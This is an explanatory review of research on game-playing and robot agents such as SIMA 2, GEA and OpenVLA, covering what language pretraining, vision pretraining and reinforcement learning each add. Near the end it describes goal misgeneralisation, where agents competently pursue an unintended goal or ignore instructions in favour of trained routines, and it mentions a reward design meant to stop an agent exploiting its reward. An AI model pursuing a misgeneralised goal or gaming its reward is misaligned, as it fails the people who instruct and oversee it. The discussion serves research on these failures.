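max(N(mₜ) − αN(mₜ₋₁), 0)

the first time a message appears in an episode. N is the novelty of a message, mₜ is the current message, and α determines how much the previous one counts. If a rare message has a novelty of 0.8, the previous message 0.2 and α is 0.5, the bonus is 0.7. L-NovelD scored 85 per cent higher than the same method without language. In another method, L-AMIGo, one network proposes messages as goals for another, and this scored 47 per cent higher than a version that used map coordinates.

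Mu and colleagues then replaced every message with an arbitrary number, so that "go to the red door" and "go to the blue door" no longer had anything in common. L-NovelD did about as well as before. Mu and colleagues conclude that language helps mainly by grouping situations, not through the meanings of individual words. This fits L-NovelD but is less convincing for L-AMIGo. L-AMIGo beat the version with coordinates by 0.27 points and the version with numbers by 0.20, which suggests that the wording mattered a great deal.

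Both studies measured learning speed or performance in RL agents. The first SIMA learned by imitation, so these results do not show how much language helped it.

### Bringing in knowledge from text

In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) directly tested what a pretrained text encoder adds. They trained agents by RL in a simulated 3D room, using only instructions built from templates. In one task, the agent had to lift the right object ("Find a pillow"). In the other, it had to place one of three objects on a bed or a tray ("Put a mug on the tray").

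Some agents used BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, while others learned their text encoders from scratch. The researchers kept BERT's weights fixed because further training on a few templates could have made it worse at understanding anything else. The tests replaced the nouns with synonyms or used instructions people had written in their own words. For the putting task, the templates contained 19 different words, while people used 180.

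Hill and colleagues also trained some agents with typing errors, replacing 1 per cent of the characters with a neighbouring key. The table shows success rates in per cent:

| Text encoder | Putting: templates | Putting: synonyms for both nouns | Putting: people's wording | Finding: people's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 98 | 10 | 42 | 66 |
| From scratch, with typing errors | 97 | 13 | 56 | 69 |
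| BERT, word vectors averaged | 99 | 57 | 49 | 76 |
| BERT with extra attention layer and typing errors | 98 | 70 | 70 | 73 |
| Human players | – | – | 69 | 75 |
| Random choice of object | 17 | 17 | 17 | 50 |

All the agents had learned the putting task almost perfectly, so their physical skills do not explain the differences. When instructions used synonyms, pretraining raised success from 13 to 70 per cent among agents trained with typing errors. Without pretraining, an agent trained only on "mug" and "tray" has no information about what "cup" and "box" refer to, whereas BERT represents related words in similar ways.

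BERT's advantage was much smaller with instructions that people wrote themselves. Among agents trained with typing errors, it was 14 percentage points in the putting task and 4 in the finding task. Some of these instructions matched the templates exactly, while others contained spelling mistakes or named the wrong object. In the putting task, the encoder trained from scratch with typing errors beat the simplest version of BERT. Training an agent on typing errors can therefore matter as much as giving it a better vocabulary.

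The best agents did about as well as people, but the human figures come from only five players and twenty episodes. The players sometimes failed because an instruction was ambiguous, such as "Put a toy on the bed" when several objects could be toys. The experiment tested new words for familiar actions and objects, so it does not show that BERT helped an agent do anything it had not learned to do.

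### Which text encoder, and which wording?

Recent experiments suggest that a larger language model does not necessarily help a robot more. *Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* compared encoders on new wordings while keeping the rest of the system the same. BERT reached 47.8 per cent, the newer NeoBERT 55.6 per cent, and the text parts of two much larger vision-language models 55.0 and 54.3 per cent. In *ALPS* (2026), replacing BERT with another pretrained encoder raised success from 82.1 to 85.2 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change ran from −0.9 to +7.1 points. Having a pretrained encoder may therefore matter much more than which one is used.

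A robot can also cope with new wording simply because it ignores the instruction. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that changes in wording had little effect on several models, and that the models tended to ignore instructions altogether. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot told to pick up salad dressing made nearly the same movements when researchers replaced the instruction with random letters.

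*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) reports that most LIBERO-Plus instructions had technical parameters from the test attached, so they were not simply natural rewordings. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff (2026) traced the effect of altered instructions inside two models. Rephrasing had relatively little effect, while removing the instruction or changing words for directions had a strong one. These models evidently use some of the language they receive, but they also reacted little when an instruction named an object that was not there, which a robot that understood its instructions should notice.

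In other tests, rewording instructions causes serious problems. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a large drop in every model it evaluated, including one designed to keep changes to its pretrained network to a minimum, even though the physical tasks stayed the same. Knowledge of synonyms helps little if the part of a model that chooses actions has learned to respond only to familiar phrases. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), success on reworded instructions ranged from 51 to 82 per cent across models.

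Training on more varied instructions can help a model handle changes in language. *CoTinyVLA* (2026) trained a small robot model on 20 versions of each of 40 instructions. When these versions were left out of training, the model's score on LIBERO-Plus's language test fell by 12.3 points, while its scores on the six other kinds of change stayed the same.

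## How much do pretrained vision and vision-language models add?

A pretrained text encoder helps an agent mainly with unfamiliar wording. Pretrained vision can help it recognise what is on the screen, and a pretrained vision-language model brings both kinds of knowledge. In the most controlled comparisons, which used simulated robot arms instead of games, pretrained agents performed two to four times as well as identical networks trained from scratch. But the pretrained models that Google DeepMind tested without game training could hardly play. A base model that answers questions better also does not reliably make a better agent.

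### SIMA without its pretrained vision

To measure what SPARC and Phenaki contributed to the first SIMA, Abi Raad and colleagues trained a version that replaced both with a ResNet, a standard image network, trained from random weights. Both versions learned the language of the instructions from scratch, so the comparison concerns only vision.

The complete agent did substantially better overall (p < 0.001). A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two agents were equally good. The results for each of the seven environments were less clear, with p-values of 0.0002, 0.14, 0.041, 0.0002, 0.244, 0.052 and 0.032. The researchers do not say which value belongs to which environment.

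Four of the seven p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the more tests there are, the more likely it is that at least one passes by chance. A strict correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.007, and only two environments pass that. Pretraining may still have helped in the other five, since a moderate benefit can easily go undetected when there are few tasks.

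The ablation also changed the architecture, because a ResNet differs from the pretrained networks it replaced. Phenaki had also been trained to predict video from SIMA's own environments, so some of its advantage may come from that training rather than from internet data. A cleaner test would have kept both architectures and reset their weights to random values. The team chose the ResNet because SPARC and Phenaki had performed poorly in preliminary experiments when trained as part of the agent. The ablation therefore gives developers a useful comparison between pretrained vision and a sensible alternative, but it does not isolate the value of internet images.

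It also leaves out unfamiliar environments, where pretrained vision might matter most. The agent without pretraining learned to act in all seven environments, and every agent the team tested in unfamiliar environments had the pretrained models.

### Captions, labels and the search for one good encoder

Earlier research had compared types of visual pretraining while keeping the architecture the same. In *Simple but Effective*, Khandelwal, Weihs and colleagues (2021) gave simulated household robots one of two ResNet-50 encoders. One had been trained to classify labelled photographs from ImageNet, and the other came from CLIP, which had been trained to match images with captions using 400 million pairs. The researchers froze the weights of both encoders and trained only the rest of the agent.

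| Task | ImageNet encoder | CLIP encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Find a type of object in RoboTHOR, a simulated home | 34% | 47% |
| Find a type of object in Habitat, which uses scans of real buildings | 13% | 18% |
| Go to given coordinates in Habitat | 94% | 97% |
| Return a room's objects to their places (the benchmark's main score) | 7% | 17% |

CLIP helped in all four tasks. It helped least with going to coordinates, which does not require the agent to recognise a target, but both agents were also close to the maximum score in that task. A larger encoder alone made little difference, since an earlier agent with a smaller ImageNet encoder had already scored 6 per cent in the room task.

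Khandelwal and colleagues also tested how well a simple classifier performed using the frozen features. CLIP's features were about 3 percentage points better than the ImageNet encoder's for detecting objects, judging whether an object was within reach and estimating free space, and 6.5 points better for locating objects. An encoder's accuracy on ImageNet poorly predicted how well an agent would find things. CLIP had trained on far more images than the ImageNet encoder, so the experiment does not show that captions caused its advantage.

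In another test, the agent had to find types of object that had never been its target in training. It succeeded about half as often as with familiar targets. Pretrained vision and language helped it find new targets, but practice with a particular target still made a large difference.

Two years later, *Where are we in the search for an Artificial Visual Cortex* (2023) still found no encoder that was best at everything. Its own encoder, VC-1, matched or beat the best earlier results on all of the study's benchmarks, but only after adaptation to each kind of task.

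### The same network with and without pretraining

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, turned existing vision-language models into robot policies in the simplest way they could. They added one special token to the end of the input and passed the model's output for that token through a small network:

action = MLP(VLM(image, instruction, action token))

Here VLM is the vision-language model, and MLP is the small network that outputs the next few arm movements. The additions make up less than 1 per cent of the weights, so differences in performance should come mostly from the base model.

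In Calvin, one of the three benchmarks, the robot trains in three versions of a tabletop scene and is then on its own in a fourth. It receives five tasks in a row, and the score is the average number it completes. The table compares the same architectures with different starting points:

| Base model | Random weights | Pretrained, vision encoder frozen | Pretrained, everything trained |
|---|---|---|---|
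| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 1.38 | 2.86 | 3.86 |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 1.77 | 2.82 | 4.06 |
| PaliGemma-1 | 1.13 | 0.50 | 3.51 |

This comparison keeps the architecture the same, which avoids the main problem with SIMA's ablation. Pretraining more than doubled the score for all three models. In SimplerEnv, where the robot learns from recordings of a real arm and is tested in simulation, pretraining raised success from 14–18 per cent to 47–55 per cent.

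However, a network with billions of random weights is a weak baseline when robot data is limited. A smaller network designed for training from scratch might have done better, just as a ResNet worked better for SIMA than untrained versions of its usual encoders. The experiment shows how much these particular networks depend on pretraining, but it probably overstates their advantage over the best robot policy a developer could train without it.

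Freezing the vision encoder hurt performance. PaliGemma did worse with a frozen pretrained vision encoder than when it started from random weights and all of them were trained. The number of trainable weights does not explain this. With its vision encoder frozen, the larger Qwen model still had 7.6 billion trainable weights, twice as many as the smaller model had in total, but it performed much worse than the smaller model with all its weights trained.

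One possible explanation is that the encoders had seen few simulated images. Another is that features suited to answering questions leave out details that a robot needs. For example, a robot needs a carrot's position to the centimetre to grip it, but a model can describe the carrot as beside a plate without that precision.

Zhang and colleagues tested the second explanation by training Qwen3VL-4B to predict robot actions from real photographs, then building a policy on it with its vision encoder frozen. The policy's success rate in SimplerEnv was 27.6 per cent without the extra training stage, 28.0 per cent when that stage trained only the language part, and 45.7 per cent when it also trained the vision encoder. Since the photographs were real, the encoder must have gained something other than familiarity with simulated graphics. But the final tests were simulated, so unfamiliar graphics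 may still have played some part.

Khandelwal and colleagues' household robots did well with a frozen vision model, probably because they moved in fixed steps such as "move ahead" and "rotate right", so recognising the apple mattered more than measuring exactly where it was. A game can require both recognising a campfire in the distance, which is more like the household tasks, and locating a small button precisely enough to click it, which is more like using a gripper.

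Zhang and colleagues conclude that vision, not language, is the main bottleneck, but their evidence about language is weaker than their evidence about vision. They froze only the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the model's input, and this made little difference. The frozen embeddings were already pretrained and the rest of the language model kept learning, so the result does not show that an agent could do without pretrained language.

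### Gemini before any game training

Google DeepMind also ran the reverse of SIMA's ablation by testing pretrained models without game training. It gave ordinary Gemini models the automatically scored tasks from SIMA 2's ten training environments. Gemini Flash-Lite's success rate was 3.2 per cent and Gemini Pro's was 7.0 per cent. Google DeepMind concludes that competent interaction with a 3D world is "not an emergent property of current large-scale pretraining" and requires its own training.

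The scores show that these models, prompted in this way, could hardly play, but not why. Google DeepMind worked hard on prompts to make the models use the required action format, but does not report how many attempts failed because of invalid commands. Without that number, we cannot distinguish a model that correctly decided to turn left but wrote the command wrongly from one that did not know where to go.

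Even a correctly written command can fail, because how far the view turns for a given mouse movement depends on the game and its settings, and a screenshot does not show this. A person would find out by moving the mouse and watching. SIMA 2 had learned such things from recordings, whereas the untuned models had to work them out during the test.

Slow responses are another possible cause of the failure, as they were for GPT-5.6 Sol in Luo and colleagues' measurements. But the slower Gemini Pro scored higher than Flash-Lite, so speed was not the only factor. Repeating the test with paused games would have shown how much of the failure came from delay.

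Google DeepMind does not say which version of Gemini it tested or how long the model took to respond. The scores are from 2025, so they are not a good estimate of what models from late 2026 could do.

After game training, SIMA 2 succeeded in about 65 per cent of tasks in familiar games, up from about 3 per cent before it. The 62-point gain can't be credited to game training alone, because pretraining may have made each recording much more useful. A model that already recognises trees mainly has to learn the controls. Measuring pretraining's contribution would require training Gemini's architecture from random weights on the same recordings, as Zhang and colleagues did with their robot models. Google DeepMind reports no such experiment.

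### Does a better base model make a better agent?

Zhang and colleagues compared nine pretrained models with 1.7 to 31 billion trained weights to see whether those that do well on general tests, such as answering questions about images, also make better robot policies. The correlation was strong in Calvin (r = 0.84) but slightly negative in SimplerEnv (−0.36) and in Libero-10, a set of ten long tasks (−0.19). A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none.

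Larger models did not consistently do better. Kosmos-2, the smallest of the nine, did worst in Calvin but best in SimplerEnv. Among the four Qwen3VL models, the one with 2 billion weights did best in Calvin, ahead of the one with 31 billion.

These correlations are rough because they cover only nine models, and the researchers had to estimate general ability from different tests for different models. The SimplerEnv score comes from only 96 attempts per model, which implies a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so much of the ranking there could be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that general test scores do not reliably predict robot performance, but weak evidence that a better base model makes no difference. Even the worst pretrained model in Calvin completed 3.1 tasks on average, far more than any network trained from scratch.

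How a developer connects the base model to the actions may also matter. *VLANeXt Family* (2026) suggests that its larger action module can make better use of a strong base model than the small one that Zhang and colleagues used. A small module keeps the comparison simple, but it may also hide some of the better models' advantage.

Zhang and colleagues tried seven sets of robot-related training data or ready-made models, and none raised the score on Calvin. Training on one dataset improved Qwen2.5VL-3B's ability to point to locations in an image by about 20 per cent, but its Calvin score fell from 3.86 to 3.78. Another dataset, with questions about robot recordings, improved the model's results on similar questions by 60 per cent, but its Calvin score fell to 3.76. The losses were small, but training the model to answer questions about a robot's next movement evidently did not teach it to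 control the robot.

### What action training erases

Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, measured how much knowledge OpenVLA had lost through training on actions. OpenVLA is a robot model built from the vision-language model Prismatic, and it represents movements with tokens that Prismatic rarely used. OpenVLA scored zero on ten of twelve tests of image understanding.

Some of the ten tests are multiple-choice, so random guessing would score well above zero. OpenVLA must therefore have stopped giving valid answers, so the scores may understate what it still knew. But knowledge that a model cannot express in words might not influence its actions either.

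Hancock and colleagues developed a gentler method, VLM2VLA. It writes movements in ordinary language, in the style of "move forward by 4.2 centimetres", so the new data resembles what the model has already seen. It also uses LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The table shows scores on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs, which is also useful for game menus:

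| Robot model | Action training | Base model's score | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Rare tokens for actions | 42.5 | 0 |
| VLM2VLA | LoRA, ordinary words for actions | 68.9 | 64.9 |
| VLM2VLA variant | LoRA, rare tokens for actions | 68.9 | 64.2 |

The two versions of VLM2VLA kept about the same amount of knowledge, so LoRA probably did most of the work of preserving it.

SIMA 2 avoided the worst losses differently, by mixing Gemini's earlier training data with the gameplay. This does not always work. The robot model π0.5 also trained on a mixture, but *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored only 8.2 per cent on a test of questions about images, compared with 53.8 per cent for its base model, PaliGemma.

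Aissi and colleagues recovered most of this ability by merging the two models. For each layer, they calculated how action training had changed the weights and split the change into separate components. The merged weights are

θ_merged = θ_base + Σₖ αₖ · (component k of the change)

where θ_base stands for PaliGemma's weights and each αₖ lies between 0 and 1. If every αₖ is 0, the layer is the same as PaliGemma's, and if every αₖ is 1, it is the same as π0.5's. A short training procedure finds values that preserve both skills.

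The merged model scored 48.7 per cent on the questions and succeeded in 88 to 93 per cent of attempts on three sets of robot tasks, compared with 88 to 96 per cent for π0.5. A cruder version, with only one α per layer, recovered much of the language ability but succeeded in less than 7 per cent of the robot tasks. One set of weights can support both abilities, but only if the developers choose carefully which changes to keep. The researchers found the values of α using recordings from the benchmark they also used to test the robot, so the merged model might do less well elsewhere.

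### Turning knowledge into action

The merged model was no better than π0.5 at the robot tasks overall, unsurprisingly, since π0.5 had already learned to do them. Preserved knowledge should matter more when a task involves something missing from the robot data. Hancock and colleagues tested this by instructing a real robot arm to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a *Pokémon* character. VLM2VLA succeeded in 60 per cent of 30 attempts.

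The variant with rare tokens had a success rate of only 30 per cent, although it had kept about as much knowledge and had learned from the same robot recordings. It also had more trouble with instructions in Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi. An agent can apparently recognise Ash Ketchum and still fail to use that knowledge when it chooses a movement. Representing actions with ordinary words may make it easier to learn to connect knowledge to movement.

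This advantage appeared only on unfamiliar tasks. When the arm just had to pick up a carrot or put it on a plate, OpenVLA did best, even though it had lost nearly all its ability to answer questions. It had trained on a much larger collection of robot recordings. VLM2VLA also took a median of 6.1 seconds to produce each group of movements, which would be far too slow for most of SIMA 2's games.

Pretraining must have supplied the names, characters and foreign words in these tests, because the robot recordings contained none of them. The precise movements came from the recordings. It is harder to say where knowledge of consequences comes from, such as knowing that a bridge will hold or that an enemy will chase the player. An agent that walks off a cliff may not have expected to fall, or may have expected to fall but pressed the wrong key. Both count as the same failure in a success rate. Researchers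 could tell them apart by showing an untuned model a game scene and a key press, and asking it which of several images comes next.

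## What does reinforcement learning add after imitation or pretraining?

An agent can learn from pretraining what a campfire looks like, and from recordings of play how to walk to one. But skilled players rarely show what to do after a mistake, so an agent that only copies them gets little practice at recovering. In several experiments, adding reinforcement learning (RL) after imitation raised success rates considerably, especially when something was in an unexpected position. RL helped much less when a familiar scene called for a different task. Google DeepMind has not published a comparison of SIMA 2 after imitation alone and after added RL.

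### How small errors compound

Suppose an agent learns to cross a narrow bridge from recordings of people who stay near the middle. If it drifts slightly to one side, it sees the bridge from an angle that is rare in its data, so its next action is less reliable and it may drift further. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (Szot, Mazoure and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem as "covariate shift", in which the agent's own errors change what it observes until its observations no longer resemble the training data.

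A short calculation gives an idea of the effect. If an agent makes a mistake in 1 per cent of its steps and a task takes 100 steps, the probability of finishing without a mistake is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An agent that is right at 99 per cent of steps would therefore fail almost two-thirds of its attempts. This assumes that the error rate is the same at every step, that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the attempt. The last assumption is usually too pessimistic, because a player can correct mistakes such as turning too far. However, assuming a constant error rate is too optimistic for an agent that has only copied people, because its first mistake makes the next one more likely.

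If the agent recovers fully from a share q of its mistakes, its success rate becomes (1 − 0.01(1 − q))¹⁰⁰:

| Share of mistakes the agent recovers from | Success rate over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 61% |
| Nine-tenths | 90% |

In this simple model, recovering from half of all mistakes is worth as much as making half as many.

Longer tasks make the problem worse. An agent that always recovers at once would make about one wrong move in 100 steps and two in 200. If it instead got every move wrong after its first mistake, it would make about 37 in 100 steps and 114 in 200. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites an older result that the performance lost to such errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

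RL addresses this directly because the agent trains on its own attempts, which include the situations its mistakes lead to.

### Learning from human feedback in the Playhouse

DeepMind tested this combination in the Playhouse before it built the first SIMA. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Interactive Agents Team, 2022) started with an agent trained by behavioural cloning. People gave the agent instructions, and annotators watched recordings and marked moments when it made progress or went wrong. They made 5.1 million marks in about 365,000 episodes, some of which showed two people playing together.

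The team used the marks to train a reward model. It is hard to say whether an agent did better at building a tower in one episode than at answering a question in another, so the model compares moments within a single episode. It assigns a utility U to everything that has happened up to a given moment. The probability that the later of two moments is better is

σ(U_later − U_earlier)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a difference of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training raises this probability if the annotator marked progress between the two moments and lowers it if the annotator marked a mistake. During RL, the agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

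rₜ = U(t+1) − U(t)

For example, if the instruction is to put a tissue roll in the bathtub, picking up the roll might raise the utility from 0 to 1, and dropping it might lower the utility back to 0. The agent gains 1 and then loses 1, so it cannot collect reward by repeatedly lifting and dropping the roll. XLand's self reward-play would have rewarded both changes.

For the RL stage, the system restored the starting state of a recorded episode and replayed the human instructor's actions while the agent acted freely. The team continued behavioural cloning at the same time. With cloning alone, the agent stopped improving on instructions of the form "Put object X next to Y" after about 700,000 updates. Adding RL roughly doubled its success rate on them.

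The agent trained with RL also did better than a cloned agent with more than twice as many parameters. In live sessions with people, the RL-trained agent succeeded in 89 per cent of interactions, which was about 93 per cent of the human success rate in the same role. RL helped more with moving and handling objects than with answering questions.

However, the RL-trained agent also learned from millions of human judgements that the cloned agent never received. The experiment does not show whether putting the same effort into recording more human play would have helped as much.

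RL also worked well only if the rewards covered what people would ask for. The Interactive Agents Team trained another agent with exact, programmed rewards on six scripted tasks. It did well on those tasks but poorly on instructions from people. Fresh feedback was more useful. In a tower-building experiment, the team trained an agent, collected feedback on its new behaviour and trained it again. After the second round, the agent scored higher than people on the tower tests.

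### Separating pretraining, imitation and RL in GEA

The Generalist Embodied Agent, or GEA, is more like SIMA 2 because it is built from a pretrained vision-language model. Szot and colleagues, at Apple and Georgia Tech, first trained it on 2.2 million successful recordings of robots, video games, navigation and phone apps. They then added RL in three environments while continuing some imitation in all of them. The combined training objective was

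L = L_RL + 0.1 · L_imitation

The tests used houses, instructions or game levels that were absent from training:

| Test | After imitation | After RL as well |
|---|---|---|
| Habitat Pick: a household robot picks up a named object | 60.5% | 82.5% |
| Procgen: 16 simple video games, as a share of an expert's score | 36.1% | 44.0% |
| LangR: a robot plans how to rearrange a home | 15.5% | 50.0% |
| Average of all other tasks, without RL | 69.5% | 70.5% |

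RL improved GEA's performance in all three environments where the agent practised. The increase in LangR probably does not come from RL alone, because the researchers also extended the agent's memory for that task from three images to 16 during RL. The average for the other tasks hardly changed, but GEA's score on Atari, which the RL stage did not include, fell from 40.3 to 32.7 per cent of human level.

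Szot and colleagues also ran experiments with a smaller version of GEA that come close to the breakdown missing for SIMA 2. All the networks in the next table had the same architecture and learned from the same collection of recordings:

| Starting point | Further training | Success in Habitat Pick |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Imitation | 9% |
| Only the language model pretrained | Imitation | 9.5% |
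| Only the vision encoder pretrained | Imitation | 34.5% |
| Complete pretrained model | Imitation | 57% |
| Complete pretrained model | Imitation, then RL | 83% |

Pretraining raised success by 48 points, and RL added another 26. The pretrained language model was almost useless without pretrained vision, but adding it to the pretrained vision encoder raised success by 22.5 points, perhaps partly because the two models had already been trained together.

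RL would not necessarily add 26 points to a different starting model. The researchers did not apply it to the network with random weights, so its effect without pretraining is unknown. In this task, RL worked best as a final step, after imitation. When the researchers applied it to the pretrained model without the imitation stage, the model never caught up even with the agent trained by imitation without RL.

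The researchers also tried two ways of learning from the agent's own attempts that needed fewer resources. One copied only the successful attempts, and the other applied RL to a fixed collection of 10,000 successes and failures. Both made the agent worse. Ordinary RL had the advantage of collecting new attempts as the agent changed, so the learning rule alone may not explain the difference. The results are still a reason for caution about self-improvement methods that imitate an agent's own successes, which SIMA 2 may use.

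The Habitat Pick recordings came from an agent that had learned by RL from scratch, knew the object's exact position and succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The full-sized GEA, which saw only images, reached 60.5 per cent by copying that agent's successes. RL then raised its success rate to 82.5 per cent, slightly above the expert's.

### Which kinds of novelty does RL help with?

Liu and colleagues compared imitation and RL using OpenVLA, a model pretrained on a large collection of robot recordings. The task was to put an object on a plate with a simulated arm. One version learned by imitation from 16,000 demonstrations, beyond which more demonstrations brought little improvement. The other learned from 140 demonstrations and then practised with RL, where it received a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it on the plate.

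In the table, "share kept" is an agent's success rate in a new situation divided by its success rate under training conditions. It shows how well each agent coped with the change, after adjusting for the RL-trained agent's higher success rate in training conditions.

| Test | Imitation: success | RL: success | Imitation: share kept | RL: share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
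| New table | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% | 90% |
| Strong image noise | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65% | 71% |
| New object | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58% | 76% |
| New wording | 67.2% | 89.1% | 86% | 95% |
| Two familiar objects, one of them named | 61.5% | 75.0% | 79% | 80% |
| New positions for object and plate | 56.8% | 80.7% | 73% | 86% |
| New starting pose for the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% | 43% | 85% |
| Object moves during the task | 28.6% | 74.5% | 37% | 79% |

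RL helped most when the arm or the object was in an unexpected position. It also helped with new objects, perhaps because the robot had learned to grasp in a way that depended less on the object's shape. It did not consistently help when the appearance of things changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that neither RL nor imitation teaches a robot to cope with more visual variety than it sees in training.

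The result for new wording may not reflect better language understanding, because the table held only one object and one plate, so a robot that ignored the instruction could still have done the right thing. The test with two familiar objects requires the robot to use the object's name, and there RL kept almost the same share as imitation. RL may have improved the robot's movements much more than its understanding of instructions.

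The robot's behaviour fits the account of compounding error. After a failed grasp, the imitating robot carried on as if it held the object, while the one trained with RL tried again. In another test, the imitating robot kept trying to grasp something it was already holding. The demonstrations came from a motion-planning program and probably contained no such mistakes. People make and correct mistakes, so RL might add less to an agent trained on human recordings. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that RL also takes more resources, because the robot needs a great deal of practice in simulation.

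In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that RL did not help the robot model π0.5 when they swapped the positions of objects or asked for a different task in a familiar scene. The RL stage used the same instructions and scenes as the recordings it had learned from, and success during training rose from about 80 to 88 per cent. Averaged over four sets of tests, success was 34 per cent with swapped objects and 18 per cent with changed tasks, both before and after RL.

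This was a single, fairly short training run, and more practice might have had some effect. But the RL stage never required the robot to respond to a familiar instruction with a different movement, whereas Liu and colleagues varied the positions of objects throughout training.

Changing the training scenes worked better. Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in mirrored or shifted scenes, where the same instruction required a different movement, and trained on the matching examples together. This raised average success with swapped objects from 36 to 59 per cent without any RL. The improved model kept most of its advantage when they applied RL to it. The situations an agent practises in can evidently matter more than whether it learns by imitation or RL.

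### What is missing for SIMA 2

Google DeepMind published separate results for SIMA 2's imitation and RL stages only on tests of code, mathematics and science. All the game results come from the finished agent, and the report's appendices don't give success rates in games before and after the RL stage.

We therefore can't tell how much of SIMA 2's improvement over the first SIMA, from 31 to 65 per cent success in familiar games, came from each of Gemini, the new data and RL. Gemini and the data might have raised success to 60 per cent, with RL adding the last 5 points, or they might have raised it to 40 per cent, with RL adding the other 25. Both possibilities fit the published results, and they would suggest very different priorities to anyone building a similar agent.

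Google DeepMind could fairly easily have measured what RL added by running the game tests on the agent from before the RL stage, which it had already tested on mathematics.

GEA's results make it plausible that RL contributed substantially to SIMA 2, but they are not enough to estimate how much. GEA's gains from RL ranged from 8 to 35 points in the environments where it practised, and SIMA 2 had different recordings, tasks and rewards.

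### Does RL create goal-directed behaviour or sharpen what is already there?

An agent is goal-directed if it changes its actions when they are not leading to the goal. One view is that RL creates this ability by rewarding results. The other is that the agent already learns the necessary behaviour from pretraining and imitation, and RL only makes the agent use it more often.

The second view fits RL's need for early successes, which also shaped XLand's choice of tasks. If an agent is rewarded only for complete success and succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts, it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts, which gives RL something to reinforce. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, it has only about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in 100,000 attempts.

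GEA's failure to catch up without imitation is consistent with this, as are its remaining weaknesses. After RL, it succeeded in 96 per cent of LangR tasks with new objects, but in none of those whose instructions depended on spatial relationships.

The XLand agent and AdA, which had no human play to copy, show that RL can also create goal-directed behaviour, but they needed billions of steps of practice and carefully chosen tasks. RL training after imitation is usually much shorter.

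OpenVLA falls between these cases. With only its general robot training, it did poorly on the pick-and-place task. With enough RL, it reached about the same level as the version first trained on the 140 demonstrations, but it needed about twice as many steps. Unlike the untuned model in the GEA experiment, though, OpenVLA could already control a robot arm before RL began.

Recovering from a failed grasp could support either view. The demonstrations probably never showed it, so in that sense it was new. But the robot could already reach for an object and close its gripper, and trying again mostly means doing so from another position. RL may have taught the robot to check its grasp and try again, while the movements came from imitation.

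RL also cannot favour the intended goal over another that earns the same reward in training. Suppose a bowl is always on the left during practice. A robot that looks for the bowl and a robot that always reaches left will both succeed, so RL will strengthen either habit. In Chen and colleagues' tests of a π0.5 model trained by imitation, 69 per cent of 381 attempts under changed conditions followed a routine from the training recordings. Practising in the original scenes did not reward the robot for abandoning such routines.

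## Do these agents pursue the goal they are given?

A success rate can't show by itself whether an agent pursues the goal it is given, because an agent acting out of habit can earn the same score. Among DeepMind's agents, the clearest direct evidence comes from the XLand agent, which switched to a new goal mid-match with almost no loss of performance. SIMA and SIMA 2 faced related tests, but their reports give no separate scores for those tests. Some comparable agents have skilfully pursued the wrong goal, and several robot models with language pretraining have carried on with a familiar task when told to do another.

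### Failing, ignoring and pursuing something else

An agent told to "go to the campfire" may fail to arrive for different reasons. It may set off in the right direction and get stuck behind a rock, which is a failure of ability. It may ignore the instruction and chop wood because players usually chopped wood in that spot. Or it may walk straight to a burning house because the only smoke in its training came from campfires. This last failure is an example of **goal misgeneralisation**, in which an agent competently pursues, in a new situation, a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

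An agent can ignore an instruction and misgeneralise a goal at the same time. For example, an agent that ignores its instruction and chops wood efficiently is still pursuing a goal, but the instruction did not influence that goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation by an agent's behaviour. An agent is capable of a task if it needs little tuning to do the task well, compared with the training needed to learn it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent is capable of the intended task in a new situation, but its behaviour there is consistent with a different goal. The definition doesn't require the agent to represent the goal internally or to want anything.

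Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put a number on goal-directedness. They compare two explanations of the path τ that a program takes. In one, the program is an agent heading for some goal. In the other, it is a "device" that follows a policy not aimed at any goal. If both are equally likely beforehand, the probability that it is an agent is

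P(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / (p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ))

where p_agent(τ) and p_device(τ) are the probabilities of the path under each explanation. In a small maze, a policy that went to the goal's old location scored 0.9999, and so did one that found the goal wherever it was. A policy that got stuck when its starting point moved scored only 0.07. The measure therefore detects goal-directed behaviour whether or not the goal is the right one. But the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments, so it can't settle the question for a game like Valheim.

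### When the room gives the task away

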